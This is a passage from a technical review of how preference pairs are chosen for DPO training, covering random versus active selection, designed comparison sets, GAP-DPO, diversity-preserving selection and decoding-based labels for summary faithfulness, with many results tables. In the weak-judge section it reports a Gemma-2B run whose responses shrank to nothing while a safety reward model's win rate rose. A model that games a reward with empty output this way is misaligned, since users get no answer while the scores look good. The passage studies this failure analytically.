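Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between the three runs per setting. The GPT-5 judges, however, favoured random pairs every time:

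| Task | Judge | Model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

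In two of the UltraFeedback settings, active selection left the model no better than before DPO. Its results on harmlessness were also weak, but it raised average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by 0.7 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 points for random pairs.

Active selection also took 20.2 times as long. One cycle of generating candidates, selecting pairs and updating the model lasted 181 seconds, against 9 seconds with random pairs, so a hundred cycles would take five hours instead of 15 minutes. The extra time might be worth it if people supplied the labels and active selection needed far fewer of them. Here, though, both methods had the same labelling budget, and active selection didn't produce a better model.

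Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because the model's own samples are already informative enough, and because modern models need little steering after pretraining. They did not test either explanation separately. They also tried only one active selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about rules that select for variety among the pairs, or about much larger models.

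### Benchmark losses under weak judges

On the harmlessness task with the DeBERTa judge, Oh and colleagues saw win rates above 90%, but benchmark scores fell by more than 10 points. One Llama model, asked what naphthalene does, replied that an election had not been rigged. In a Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose from 50% to more than 70%. An empty response can't be harmful, which may be why a safety reward model scored it well.

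Gemma-2B on harmlessness is also the best case for active selection. With the Beaver judge, random pairs lowered benchmark accuracy by 9.55 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.90, while active selection left it unchanged. The table shows every setting in which either method lowered accuracy by more than nine points on average, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Task | Judge | Model | Random pairs | Active selection |
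|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −0.68 ± 0.72 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
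| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

Oh and colleagues take the harmlessness results to suggest that active selection may prevent collapse in fragile models. The standard deviations make this evidence weaker than it looks. With three runs, a mean of −9.55 and a standard deviation of 15.90 imply that one run lost about 28 points and the other two barely changed. If each large loss in the table also comes from one failed run, random selection failed in six of 81 runs and active selection in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

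The UltraFeedback rows also show that neither active selection nor a stronger reward model reliably prevented collapse. No model trained with a GPT-5 judge lost more than 0.1 points on average. The most consistent evidence for active selection comes from Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge. Both methods reached win rates of about 97%, but benchmark scores fell by 5.3 points with random pairs and 2.1 with active selection, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.9.

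### Designing the whole set of comparisons

The active rule rates each pair separately, so it can spend many labels on pairs that all teach the same thing. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead choose the whole set together, before any labelling. They look for the distribution D over pairs that minimises

```
tr( I · Σ_D⁻¹ )

Σ_D = average of g·gᵀ over pairs drawn from D
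g   = gradient of β · ( h(y_1) − h(y_2) ) with respect to the parameters
```

The vector g shows which changes to the model's parameters a comparison can inform, and Σ_D collects this information over the whole set. The matrix I, the Fisher information, measures how strongly each parameter change affects the model's output. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product. It is large when the comparisons reveal little about changes that matter a great deal. (Where Σ_D has no ordinary inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

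Suppose a model has two parameters, the first with nine times the influence of the second, and each comparison gives information about only one of them. If a share q of the labels goes to the first parameter, the trace is 9/q + 1/(1 − q). An even split gives 18 + 2 = 20. Giving the first parameter three quarters of the labels gives the minimum, 12 + 4 = 16. Reaching the same value of trace/n therefore takes 20% fewer labels than with an even split.

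This quantity matters because the main theorem of Han and colleagues uses it to bound the shortfall, which is how far the trained model falls below the best possible value of reward minus penalty. When the number of labelled pairs, n, is large enough, the shortfall after DPO is with high probability at most a constant times trace/n. No training method can get the average shortfall below β/2 times the average of trace/n, where both averages are taken over a range of possible targets. The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model being trained can represent the ideal outcome exactly.

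The best D depends on the parameters of that ideal model, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues therefore calculate D at the starting model and prove that this loses little if the two models are close. Unlike the active rule, their method can work before training begins, because the gradients of the implicit margins are not zero at that point, even though the margins themselves are.

In simulations with known rewards, the design's shortfall was 4–44% smaller than that of one competing selection method and 58–61% smaller than that of another. Pairs drawn according to the model's own probabilities, the simulated counterpart of pairing random samples, did poorly. But the simulation gave the model only a small set of possible responses and concentrated its probability on a few of them, so samples repeated more often than random samples of real text usually do.

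Han and colleagues also trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. They generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and labelled one pair per prompt. The design picked one of the 28 possible pairs, while the baseline took the first two responses, effectively a random pair. Over 80 runs, the designed pairs gave higher reward for the same drift from the reference model. The design also did better at choosing which 175 of 1,000 prompts to label.

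A larger test on Anthropic's data is less relevant, because its pairs were selected from 160,800 existing ones instead of the model's own samples. At budgets of 80,400 and 96,480 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged the output of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the designed selection better than the baseline's. The baseline used the first pairs in the dataset, which is a random selection only if the pairs are in random order. They may not be, because the dataset combines helpfulness and harmlessness collections.

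### Weighting a score gap by the size of the update

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, propose GAP-DPO for teaching a model to write like a particular user. It scores every candidate and then picks the pair (a, b), with a as the chosen response, that maximises

```
σ( −z ) · ( q(a) − q(b) ),     z = β · ( h(a) − h(b) )
```

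Here q is the external score, which Jin and colleagues call utility and measure by word overlap with the user's real text. The σ factor is the pair's weight in the DPO gradient, calculated with an earlier or auxiliary version of the model. The product estimates how much one training step on the pair would raise the model's average score. This estimate relies on the approximation that different responses have unrelated gradients of equal size, which is doubtful for near-identical texts.

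Both GAP-DPO and the active rule use the implicit margin, but GAP-DPO selects pairs after the better response is known, so it can pick out those the model ranks wrongly. Suppose one pair has a score gap of 0.3 and the model ranks it correctly, with z = 2. Its value is σ(−2) × 0.3 ≈ 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036. Another pair has a smaller gap of 0.2, but the model ranks it wrongly, with z = −2. Its value is σ(2) × 0.2 ≈ 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.176, so GAP-DPO selects it. Without the σ factor, the rule would pair the best response with the worst.

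Jin and colleagues tested both versions on LLaMA2-7B with ten samples per prompt. The figures below are ROUGE-1 scores multiplied by 100. ROUGE-1 measures how much a response's individual words overlap with those in the user's text.

| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.7 | 44.1 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| DPO: user's text over a model sample | 24.9 | 32.7 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
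| DPO: highest over lowest implicit reward | 41.7 | 46.4 | 19.6 | 33.9 |
| DPO: largest score gap | 44.8 | 49.6 | 25.1 | 38.3 |
| DPO: score gap weighted by σ | 44.8 | 49.9 | 26.4 | 38.6 |

Most of the gain came from the score gap. The σ factor added 1.3 points on headlines and at most 0.3 elsewhere. Choosing both responses by implicit reward, with no external check on their order, did worse on all four tasks. However, overlap with the user's text was used both to select the training pairs and to grade the models, so the comparison favours selection rules that use overlap.

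### Why designed selection sometimes wins

GAP-DPO doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues' results, because Jin and colleagues never compared it with random pairs labelled using the same score. It also needs a score for every candidate, so it can't reduce the number of labels needed. Its results show that a good external score helps in picking pairs, but they don't show that useful pairs can be predicted without one.

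The film-review experiment by Han and colleagues is a fairer challenge because its baseline was effectively random, but it used only 175 labels and an old model with under a billion parameters. Muldrew and colleagues also used small models and at most 768 labels, whereas Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps in batches of 64. When there are few labels, each uninformative pair wastes a larger share of them. A large random sample is likely to include most of the useful comparisons anyway.

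The training procedures also differed. Muldrew and colleagues restarted from the original model after each new batch of labels and trained on all the pairs collected so far, while Oh and colleagues kept updating the same model. Restarting protects a model from the lasting effects of one bad batch, but it takes more compute. Nobody has tried the design of Han and colleagues in online training with modern models, which would show whether the weakness comes from active selection in general or from the entropy-and-margin rule.

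### Rare good responses against common poor ones

Pairs can also be selected to keep a model's responses varied. DPO on best-versus-worst pairs tends to concentrate probability on a few high-scoring responses. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counters this by choosing a rare response from the top of the score range and rejecting a common one from the bottom. A threshold ρ sets how much of the range counts as top or bottom.

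For example, the eight library summaries scored 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 9, a range of 7 points. With ρ = 0.3, the top group includes scores of at least 6.9 and the bottom group scores of at most 4.1. The rule chooses the least probable of the summaries that scored 7, 7 and 9, and rejects the more probable of the two that scored 2 and 3. With ρ = 0, the rule becomes best-versus-worst. Larger values let it reject poor responses that the model tends to write, instead of the rare failures that a large pool can contain.

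Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with 32 sampled responses to each. They measured variety by the number of different words in 32 responses to the same prompt, and quality by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Different words | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,393 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
| Best-versus-worst DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
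| ρ = 0.1 | 1,181 | 42.7% | 1,978 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 1,178 | 44.1% | 1,835 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,327 | 41.7% | 1,985 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

Up to ρ = 0.4, the rule restored much or all of the lost variety without lowering the win rate. The win rates were 0.4 to 2.8 points above that of ordinary DPO, but each has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even the largest difference could be due to chance. Quality dropped sharply at ρ = 0.5, where the two groups meet in the middle and the chosen response may be barely better than the rejected one. Responses also became much longer, which accounts for some of the extra words. If the rule measures rarity by total log-probability, as it did in the paper's story experiments, long responses count as rare and training favours them.

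The effect was larger on narrow creative tasks. The original Llama model named more than 10% of its invented characters Astrid. Training with the new rule made names, cities and occupations up to 30% more varied than in the original model and up to 46% more varied than after online DPO. When the model suggested five keywords for a story, ρ = 0.3 gave 75% more variety than ordinary DPO, with a 6% lower quality score.

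Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, later tested a version of the rule by counting how many meaningfully different answers a model gives when it responds repeatedly to the same prompt. They found no increase over the starting model. The number changed by 0% for Qwen3-4B, −6% for OLMo-3-7B and −4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary DPO cut Llama's number much more, from 5.16 to 3.67, compared with 4.97 under the rule. The rule therefore seems better at preventing a loss of variety than at adding any, at least outside narrow tasks.

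Samuel and colleagues suspect that an instruction-tuned model no longer writes some kinds of answer often enough for any selection rule to find them. Their method adds samples from the base model, which the instruction-tuned model rewrites in its own style. It then pairs responses with similar quality scores and marks as chosen the one that differs more from the rest of the pool. This raised the number of different answers from 5.57 to 7.43 for OLMo-3-7B. Random pairs from the same pool raised it only to 5.76, so the new candidates added little variety unless the pairs were also selected for it.

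## Beam search output as chosen, random sample as rejected

Model-based preference optimisation (MPO), from Choi and colleagues, labels responses by how they were decoded, so it doesn't need the scorer or judge that nearly all the rules so far use to decide which response is better. The model summarises each text twice, once by beam search and once by random sampling. The beam search summary is always the chosen response and the random sample is always the rejected one, so the method works only if beam search produces the more faithful summaries.

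### How much more faithful beam search is

The main evidence comes from Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*. They ran BART, a summarisation model with 406 million parameters, with beam search (keeping 10 partial texts), greedy decoding and nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, here 0.9. Human raters checked 200 summaries per method on each of two news datasets. The table also gives the error rate according to DAE, an automatic faithfulness measure.

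| Decoding | BBC: raters found no error | CNN and Daily Mail: raters found no error | BBC: DAE error rate | CNN and Daily Mail: DAE error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 43.5% | 98.0% | 63.5% | 3.3% |
| Greedy | 45.0% | 92.5% | 65.4% | 8.2% |
| Nucleus sampling | 32.0% | 81.5% | 76.2% | 21.6% |

Sampling did worst on every measure. Beam search had no clear lead over greedy decoding on the one-sentence BBC summaries, where the raters' figures for the two differed by three summaries out of 200. More than half of the BBC beam search summaries contained an error, so a chosen response can easily be unfaithful.

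BART's sampling results on BBC articles hardly change as p goes from 0.1 to 0.9, although sampling with p = 0.1 should be almost the same as greedy decoding. The p setting probably had no effect in those runs. It worked normally with PEGASUS, another summarisation model, and the decoding methods ranked in the same order, with DAE error rates of 66.5% for beam search, 68.3% for greedy decoding and 76.2% for sampling with p = 0.9.

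Wan and colleagues also found that as beam search kept more partial texts, the list it produced contained more faithful summaries, but the top one improved only slightly. MPO uses the top one, so it often leaves a more faithful summary unused.

A rule based on averages also gets individual pairs wrong, as Ye and colleagues point out. The risk is probably greater with newer models, whose random samples are better. On Reddit posts, the AlignScore gap between beam search and a random sample was 29 points for GPT-J but only 8 for Llama 3.2 3B. (The next section covers their 2026 retest of MPO.)

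### Why Choi and colleagues avoided human preferences

A large set of human preferences for Reddit summaries already existed, but Choi and colleagues argue that such preferences are a poor guide to faithfulness, citing *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). In that study, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, including summaries and how-to answers, for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and much more than factual errors or contradictions of the source did.

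Crowdworkers also miss many errors when told to look for them. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound confident or cautious, then checked some of the outputs themselves.

| Tone of the output | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Contradicts the prompt: crowdworkers | Contradicts the prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
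| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |

The researchers' figures come from about 60 outputs per tone, enough to show that crowdworkers overlook most errors in normal and confident text, but too few to compare the true error rates of the three tones. Confident text also got higher quality ratings, so training on human preferences could make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

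### The experiment and the GPT-J results

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-J, Mistral 7B and LLaMA2 7B to write one-sentence summaries of Reddit posts and BBC articles. After SFT on human summaries, each model generated one preference pair for every text in a separate portion of the data, which gave about 6,450 Reddit pairs and 11,300 BBC pairs. Beam search used a beam width of six, and random sampling used a temperature of 5 for GPT-J and 1 for the other two models. They then trained each model on its pairs with DPO for one epoch, with a batch size of four and β of 0.5. Each result comes from a single run.

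The GPT-J experiments on Reddit posts compared MPO with further SFT on human summaries, SFT on the beam search summaries alone, and two methods that used the human preferences, DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The trained models wrote their test summaries by beam search, except in the column marked greedy.

| Training after SFT | Response ratio | AlignScore | AlignScore (greedy) | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
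|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 89.21 | 83.54 | 64.18 | 26.74 |
| SFT on more human summaries | 93.8% | 87.29 | 82.30 | 61.50 | 27.47 |
| PPO on human preferences | 100.0% | 83.10 | 75.88 | 54.40 | 23.55 |
| DPO on human preferences | 98.3% | 88.12 | 82.55 | 61.70 | 27.24 |
| SFT on beam search summaries | 66.8% | 89.90 | 82.04 | 76.58 | 24.38 |
| MPO | 99.9% | 91.61 | 86.82 | 72.10 | 26.10 |

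MPO raised AlignScore by 2.4 points and FactCC by 7.9, but lowered ROUGE-L by 0.6. Both methods that used human preferences lowered AlignScore and FactCC, as expected from the argument about overlooked errors.

Switching the untrained model from greedy decoding to beam search raised AlignScore by 5.7 points, more than MPO added under either decoding method. With greedy decoding, the MPO model was less faithful than the untrained model with beam search, but training closed more than half of the 5.7-point gap. This is useful because generating GPT-J's summaries took about 20 hours with beam search and five and a half with greedy decoding.

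### Training on the beam search summaries alone

SFT on the beam search summaries worked less well than MPO, which suggests that good chosen responses are not enough on their own. SFT gave the highest FactCC score, but its response ratio was only 66.8%. The paper does not define this ratio, which is most likely the share of posts for which the model produced a usable summary. If so, a third of the posts got an incomplete summary or none.

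The untrained model had the same problem to a lesser degree, with a ratio of 81.2%. Under greedy decoding every model's ratio was above 99%, so the problem comes from how beam search picks its output. As Choi and colleagues define it, beam search ranks texts by total log-probability, which falls with every added token, so an empty text can outrank a complete summary. If the training data included such empty outputs, SFT on them would have made the problem worse.

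If the scores leave out posts without a summary, the models were scored on different posts, and the greedy results are the fairer comparison. Those results are somewhat better for MPO. With greedy decoding, MPO raised AlignScore by 3.3 points instead of 2.4, and raised ROUGE-L from 26.0 to 26.5 instead of lowering it. SFT on the beam search summaries lowered the greedy AlignScore by 1.5 points.

The next table gives AlignScore for all three models, again with beam search at test time.

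| Texts | Model | SFT only | SFT on more human summaries | SFT on beam search summaries | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GPT-J | 89.2 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 91.6 |
| Reddit | Mistral | 87.9 | 86.7 | 84.0 | 92.1 |
| Reddit | LLaMA2 | 84.9 | 87.9 | 81.1 | 85.3 |
| BBC | GPT-J | 64.0 | 62.5 | 66.4 | 65.3 |
| BBC | Mistral | 66.3 | 65.0 | 63.7 | 68.6 |
| BBC | LLaMA2 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 47.0 | 67.3 |

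SFT on the beam search summaries made the model less faithful in four of the six settings, by almost 19 points for LLaMA2 on BBC articles. MPO used the same summaries as chosen responses and improved on the SFT model every time. For Mistral and LLaMA2, the rejected responses were ordinary random samples from the starting model, so on average the first step of DPO should match SFT on the chosen responses. By the end of training, though, the two methods gave clearly different results.

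### The small gain for LLaMA2

On Reddit posts, MPO raised LLaMA2's AlignScore only from 84.92 to 85.33. A 0.41-point difference from one training run is too small to distinguish from no effect. SFT on more human summaries raised the score by 3.01 points. On BBC articles, MPO raised it by 1.5 points, but extra SFT gave almost the same improvement.

Choi and colleagues also tested the Reddit version of LLaMA2 with four other decoding methods. MPO scored higher than SFT with each, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. All five comparisons use the same two models, so they aren't independent confirmations.

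One possible explanation is that LLaMA2's samples were not bad enough. On Reddit posts, its beam search summaries outscored its samples by 20 AlignScore points, compared with 29 for Mistral, which gained 4.3 points from MPO. But GPT-J had a gap of 65 points and gained only 2.4, so a wider gap doesn't reliably give a larger gain. Choi and colleagues did not train any model at both temperatures, so the effect of temperature can't be separated from differences between the models.

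### What a temperature of 5 does to a summary

Choi and colleagues raised GPT-J's temperature because sampled summaries are not always less faithful than beam search ones. A temperature of 5 makes the labels much more reliable, since almost any summary is better than one sampled at that temperature.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and each of 50,000 others a probability of 0.00001. A temperature of 5 turns these into weights of 0.87 and 0.1 before rescaling. The 50,000 unlikely tokens have a combined weight of 5,000, so the likely token comes up about once in 5,700 draws. If the sampler can use the whole vocabulary, a temperature-5 summary of the library item would read something like "ligament Tuesday upon quartz sells Norwegian bracket". It would also usually run to the 50-token limit, because the token that ends the text becomes just as unlikely as the others.

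The paper prints none of these texts, but its scores fit this description. GPT-J's temperature-5 outputs for Reddit posts had an AlignScore of 24.7, compared with 57.7 at temperature 1 and 89.2 for beam search. They also shared almost no two-word sequences with the beam search summaries of the same posts.

A rejected text like this contains no plausible falsehoods, so it can't directly teach the model not to write that the council voted unanimously or that the closure would save £2 million. The model also hardly ever writes such gibberish under normal decoding, so learning to avoid it might not change its summaries at all. With β at 0.5, a pair's weight in the gradient drops to 1% once the chosen log-ratio exceeds the rejected one by 9.2. For a 50-token rejected text, the model can reach that point by making each token 17% less likely, for example by lowering a token's probability from 0.00001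 to 0.0000083, without changing the probability of the chosen summary.

The other combinations of pairs that Choi and colleagues tried on GPT-J and Reddit posts help to test this:

| Chosen | Rejected | AlignScore | BARTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 89.21 | −1.25 | 26.74 |
| Beam search | Temperature 5 | 91.61 | −1.10 | 26.10 |
| Greedy | Temperature 5 | 90.57 | −1.20 | 26.87 |
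| Temperature 5 | Beam search | 87.59 | −1.36 | 27.24 |
| Beam search | Greedy | 51.96 | −4.63 | 0.87 |

In the fourth row, training favoured gibberish over real summaries for about 1,600 updates, yet AlignScore fell by only 1.6 points and ROUGE-L rose. Choi and colleagues note that the summaries in their example stayed similar when they swapped the labels. One would expect this if the model can satisfy such pairs through tiny changes to the probabilities of tokens it almost never writes.

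The order of the labels still had some effect, since the two orders ended 4.0 AlignScore points apart. GPT-J's AlignScore with greedy decoding also rose by 3.3 points, so MPO must have done more than shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Such a shift, like lowering the temperature, would have left the most probable token at each step unchanged, and greedy decoding would have produced the same summaries as before.

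The model may have learned to prefer words that appear in the post. Beam search summaries are full of such words and gibberish has few, so this preference would distinguish the chosen from the rejected response in nearly every pair. It would improve faithfulness by making the model copy more. SFT on the beam search summaries would not teach this preference as strongly, because it gives the model no contrasting text.

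The model collapsed when it was trained with beam search output as chosen and greedy output as rejected, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the two texts. Its output had almost nothing in common with the human summaries but still scored 52 out of 100 on AlignScore, so a moderate AlignScore doesn't guarantee that a text is even a summary.

### Better search for the chosen response

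Using greedy summaries instead of beam search ones as the chosen responses lowered AlignScore by about one point. The model still did better than without DPO, although GPT-J's greedy summaries are on average much less faithful than the beam search summaries it could already write. The model therefore became better than its chosen responses, as Tulu did when Geng and colleagues trained it on pairs from weaker models.

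Choi and colleagues also tried the lookahead method of Wan and colleagues. Before choosing each token, this method completes the summary from each of the five most probable tokens, scores each completed summary for faithfulness and adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability. If the article reports a 7–4 vote, a token that leads to "The council voted 7–4" gets a higher faithfulness score than one that leads to "The council voted unanimously", even if it is less probable under the model. Adding lookahead to beam search raised the share of BART's BBC summaries in which human raters found no error from 43.5% to 56.5%.

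| BART on BBC articles | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.86 | 36.42 |
| MPO with beam search summaries as chosen | 66.42 | 35.78 |
| Lookahead decoding, no DPO | 67.78 | 34.30 |
| MPO with lookahead summaries as chosen | 68.85 | 34.93 |

Better decoding alone improved BART more than ordinary MPO did, and combining the two worked best. However, lookahead relies on an automatic faithfulness score, so this version of MPO needs a scorer, unlike ordinary MPO. Its practical advantage is speed, because it needs lookahead only when creating the pairs. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, beam search with lookahead took 3 seconds per summary, against 0.39 for greedy decoding.

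### Overall quality

To measure overall quality, Choi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare GPT-J's Reddit summaries after MPO with those of two other versions of the model. They left out posts where the two versions being compared wrote the same summary.

| MPO compared with | MPO win rate, greedy | MPO win rate, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.3% | 59.4% |
| DPO on human preferences | 50.3% | 47.3% |

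With more than 5,000 comparisons in each cell, the standard error is about 0.7 points. MPO therefore tied with DPO on human preferences under greedy decoding and lost by a small but real margin under beam search, despite an AlignScore 3.5 points higher. The judge evidently considered more than faithfulness.

Choi and colleagues suggest fluency, though they never measured it. Their example is a post from a woman confused about a male friend. The MPO summary starts "Became really good friends with a guy", which has no subject and is taken almost word for word from the post. The DPO summary is a complete and balanced sentence, but the post doesn't support part of it. They also note that the DPO model had far more training data, with several pairs per post where MPO had one. A fair test of the two sources of labels would use the same number of pairs for both.

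Ten students judged ten posts each, and they preferred summaries from MPO to those from DPO trained on human preferences for 51 of the 100 posts. Choi and colleagues chose the posts to test AlignScore. They took 50 where only the MPO summary scored above 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 50 where only the DPO summary did, so the result doesn't mean that the two methods are equally good on a typical post.

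| Summary above 0.5 on AlignScore | Preferred MPO | Preferred DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Only MPO | 35 | 15 |
| Only DPO | 16 | 34 |

The students preferred the summary with the higher AlignScore in 69 cases, so AlignScore has some connection with human preference. The 51% figure follows largely from the even split between the two groups. With twice as many posts from the first group as from the second, the same preferences would give MPO a win rate of 57%. Most importantly, the study left out all the posts where both summaries scored above 0.5 or both scored below it.

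The students also marked which summaries were inconsistent with the post. They marked only the MPO summary in 29 cases, only the DPO summary in 36, both in 25 and neither in 10. Choi and colleagues call DPO significantly worse here, but a split of 36 to 29 could easily arise by chance.

### Copying from the source over repeated rounds

A model can become more faithful just by copying from the source. "Residents have asked for a review" is a faithful summary of the library item because it repeats a sentence from the item, but it leaves out the closure.

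Choi and colleagues repeated MPO for three rounds on Reddit posts. In each round, the latest model wrote the chosen summaries by beam search, while the original SFT model supplied the rejected samples. They lowered the sampling temperature from 5 to 3 and then to 1, to make the pairs harder as the model improved. Faithfulness rose with each round, but so did the share of each summary copied directly from the post.

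The example is a post by someone who wants to become an anaesthesiologist. After the first round, the summary contained this wish and a question about what the process is like. After the second, it included a question copied from the title. After the third, it opened with the whole title, including a question about whether any doctors were "lurking".

Choi and colleagues trace the problem to the original model's beam search summaries, which already contained a little copied text. Training on them as chosen responses increases the copying, so the next round starts from summaries with more copied text. The rejected samples don't stop this, because they come from the original model and never copy too much. Rejecting summaries that do copy too much would counteract the increase, but MPO cannot identify them.

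Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern using SFT without rejected responses. Their teacher model wrote ten candidates by beam search, and they kept the one that scored best on BS-Fact, which measures how close a summary's words are in meaning to the source's. They trained a student model on these summaries and the human ones, then used it as the teacher for the next round. From the first round to the fifth, the DAE error rate on BBC articles fell from 58.8% to 45.9%, and ROUGE-L fell from 36.6 to 33.6. They didn't report how much the summaries copied in each round. Some of the fall in ROUGE-L may be harmless, because more than 70% of the human summaries in this dataset contain unsupported content.

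They did measure copying for lookahead, using a score for original wording. Compared with ordinary beam search, lookahead lowered this score by 7% and increased the share of error-free BBC summaries by 30% in relative terms. The two measures have different scales, so we can't tell from these percentages how much of the gain came from copying.

Wan and colleagues also tried adding the score for original wording to the lookahead score, with a weight of 0.25 against 0.75 for faithfulness. This reduced copying but made the summaries slightly less faithful. Such summaries could serve as the chosen responses in MPO, but Choi and colleagues used only the original lookahead method and trained on its summaries for a single round.

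## Near-identical summaries labelled by several metrics

GPT-J collapsed when Choi and colleagues trained it to prefer its beam search summaries over its greedy ones. Ye and colleagues trained models on the same kind of pair and got large gains in faithfulness. The main difference is how the pairs are labelled. Choi and colleagues always mark the beam search summary as chosen, while Ye and colleagues score both summaries with two automatic faithfulness metrics and keep the pair only if the metrics agree on which is better.

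### From two summaries to a labelled pair

Each pair consists of the model's most probable summary from beam search and either the second-ranked beam search summary or the greedy summary. The two usually differ by only a few words, so a difference in their scores is more likely to come from facts than from style. Pairs with similar scores taught the model little in the chat experiments, but in summarisation a single changed word can make a summary false.

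SBERTScore turns every sentence into a vector, finds the source sentence closest to each summary sentence, and averages the similarities. SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model to estimate whether each summary sentence follows from each source sentence. It then sorts these estimates into bins and converts the counts into a score with a small trained layer. Ye and colleagues chose these metrics because they need little compute, although better ones exist.

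Suppose the most probable summary of the library item is "Millbrook council voted to close the town's library in March", with an SBERTScore of 0.86 and a SummaC score of 0.74. The table shows what would happen if it were paired with each of three other summaries (all scores are invented).

| Other summary | SBERTScore | SummaC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Millbrook council voted to close the town's library on Tuesday" | 0.84 | 0.31 | Kept, with the first summary as chosen |
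| "Millbrook council voted 7–4 to close the town's library in March" | 0.91 | 0.83 | Kept, with the other summary as chosen |
| "Millbrook council voted on Tuesday to reopen the town's library" | 0.88 | 0.12 | Dropped |

Always choosing the top beam search summary would reverse the labels in the second row. In the third row, SBERTScore scores a false summary higher because the summary shares so many words with the source. The filter prevents a wrong label, but it also discards a pair that would have been useful if labelled correctly.

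### Results for four models

Ye and colleagues tested BART, GPT-J, Llama 3.2 3B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows AlignScore before and after DPO with whichever of the two pair types worked better.

| Model | BBC: before | BBC: after | Reddit: before | Reddit: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4B) | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
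| GPT-J (6B) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

BART ended up level with models many times its size. GPT-J, which is twice as large as Llama, gained six times as much on BBC articles. SFT explains such differences better than size does. BART and GPT-J had been through SFT on the human summaries of those articles, most of which contain unsupported content, while the two newer models received only an instruction to summarise. Much of the gain for BART and GPT-J may therefore come from undoing a tendency to add unsupported content that they learned in SFT.

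FactCC rose and ROUGE-L fell in all eight settings. Ye and colleagues suspect that the labels for the reasoning model are noisy because the metrics score the final summary and ignore errors in the reasoning before it.

### What the second metric and the filter add

A single metric was unreliable. The next table shows AlignScore on BBC articles for pairs made from the top two beam search summaries.

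| Model | Before | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both, no filter | Both, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

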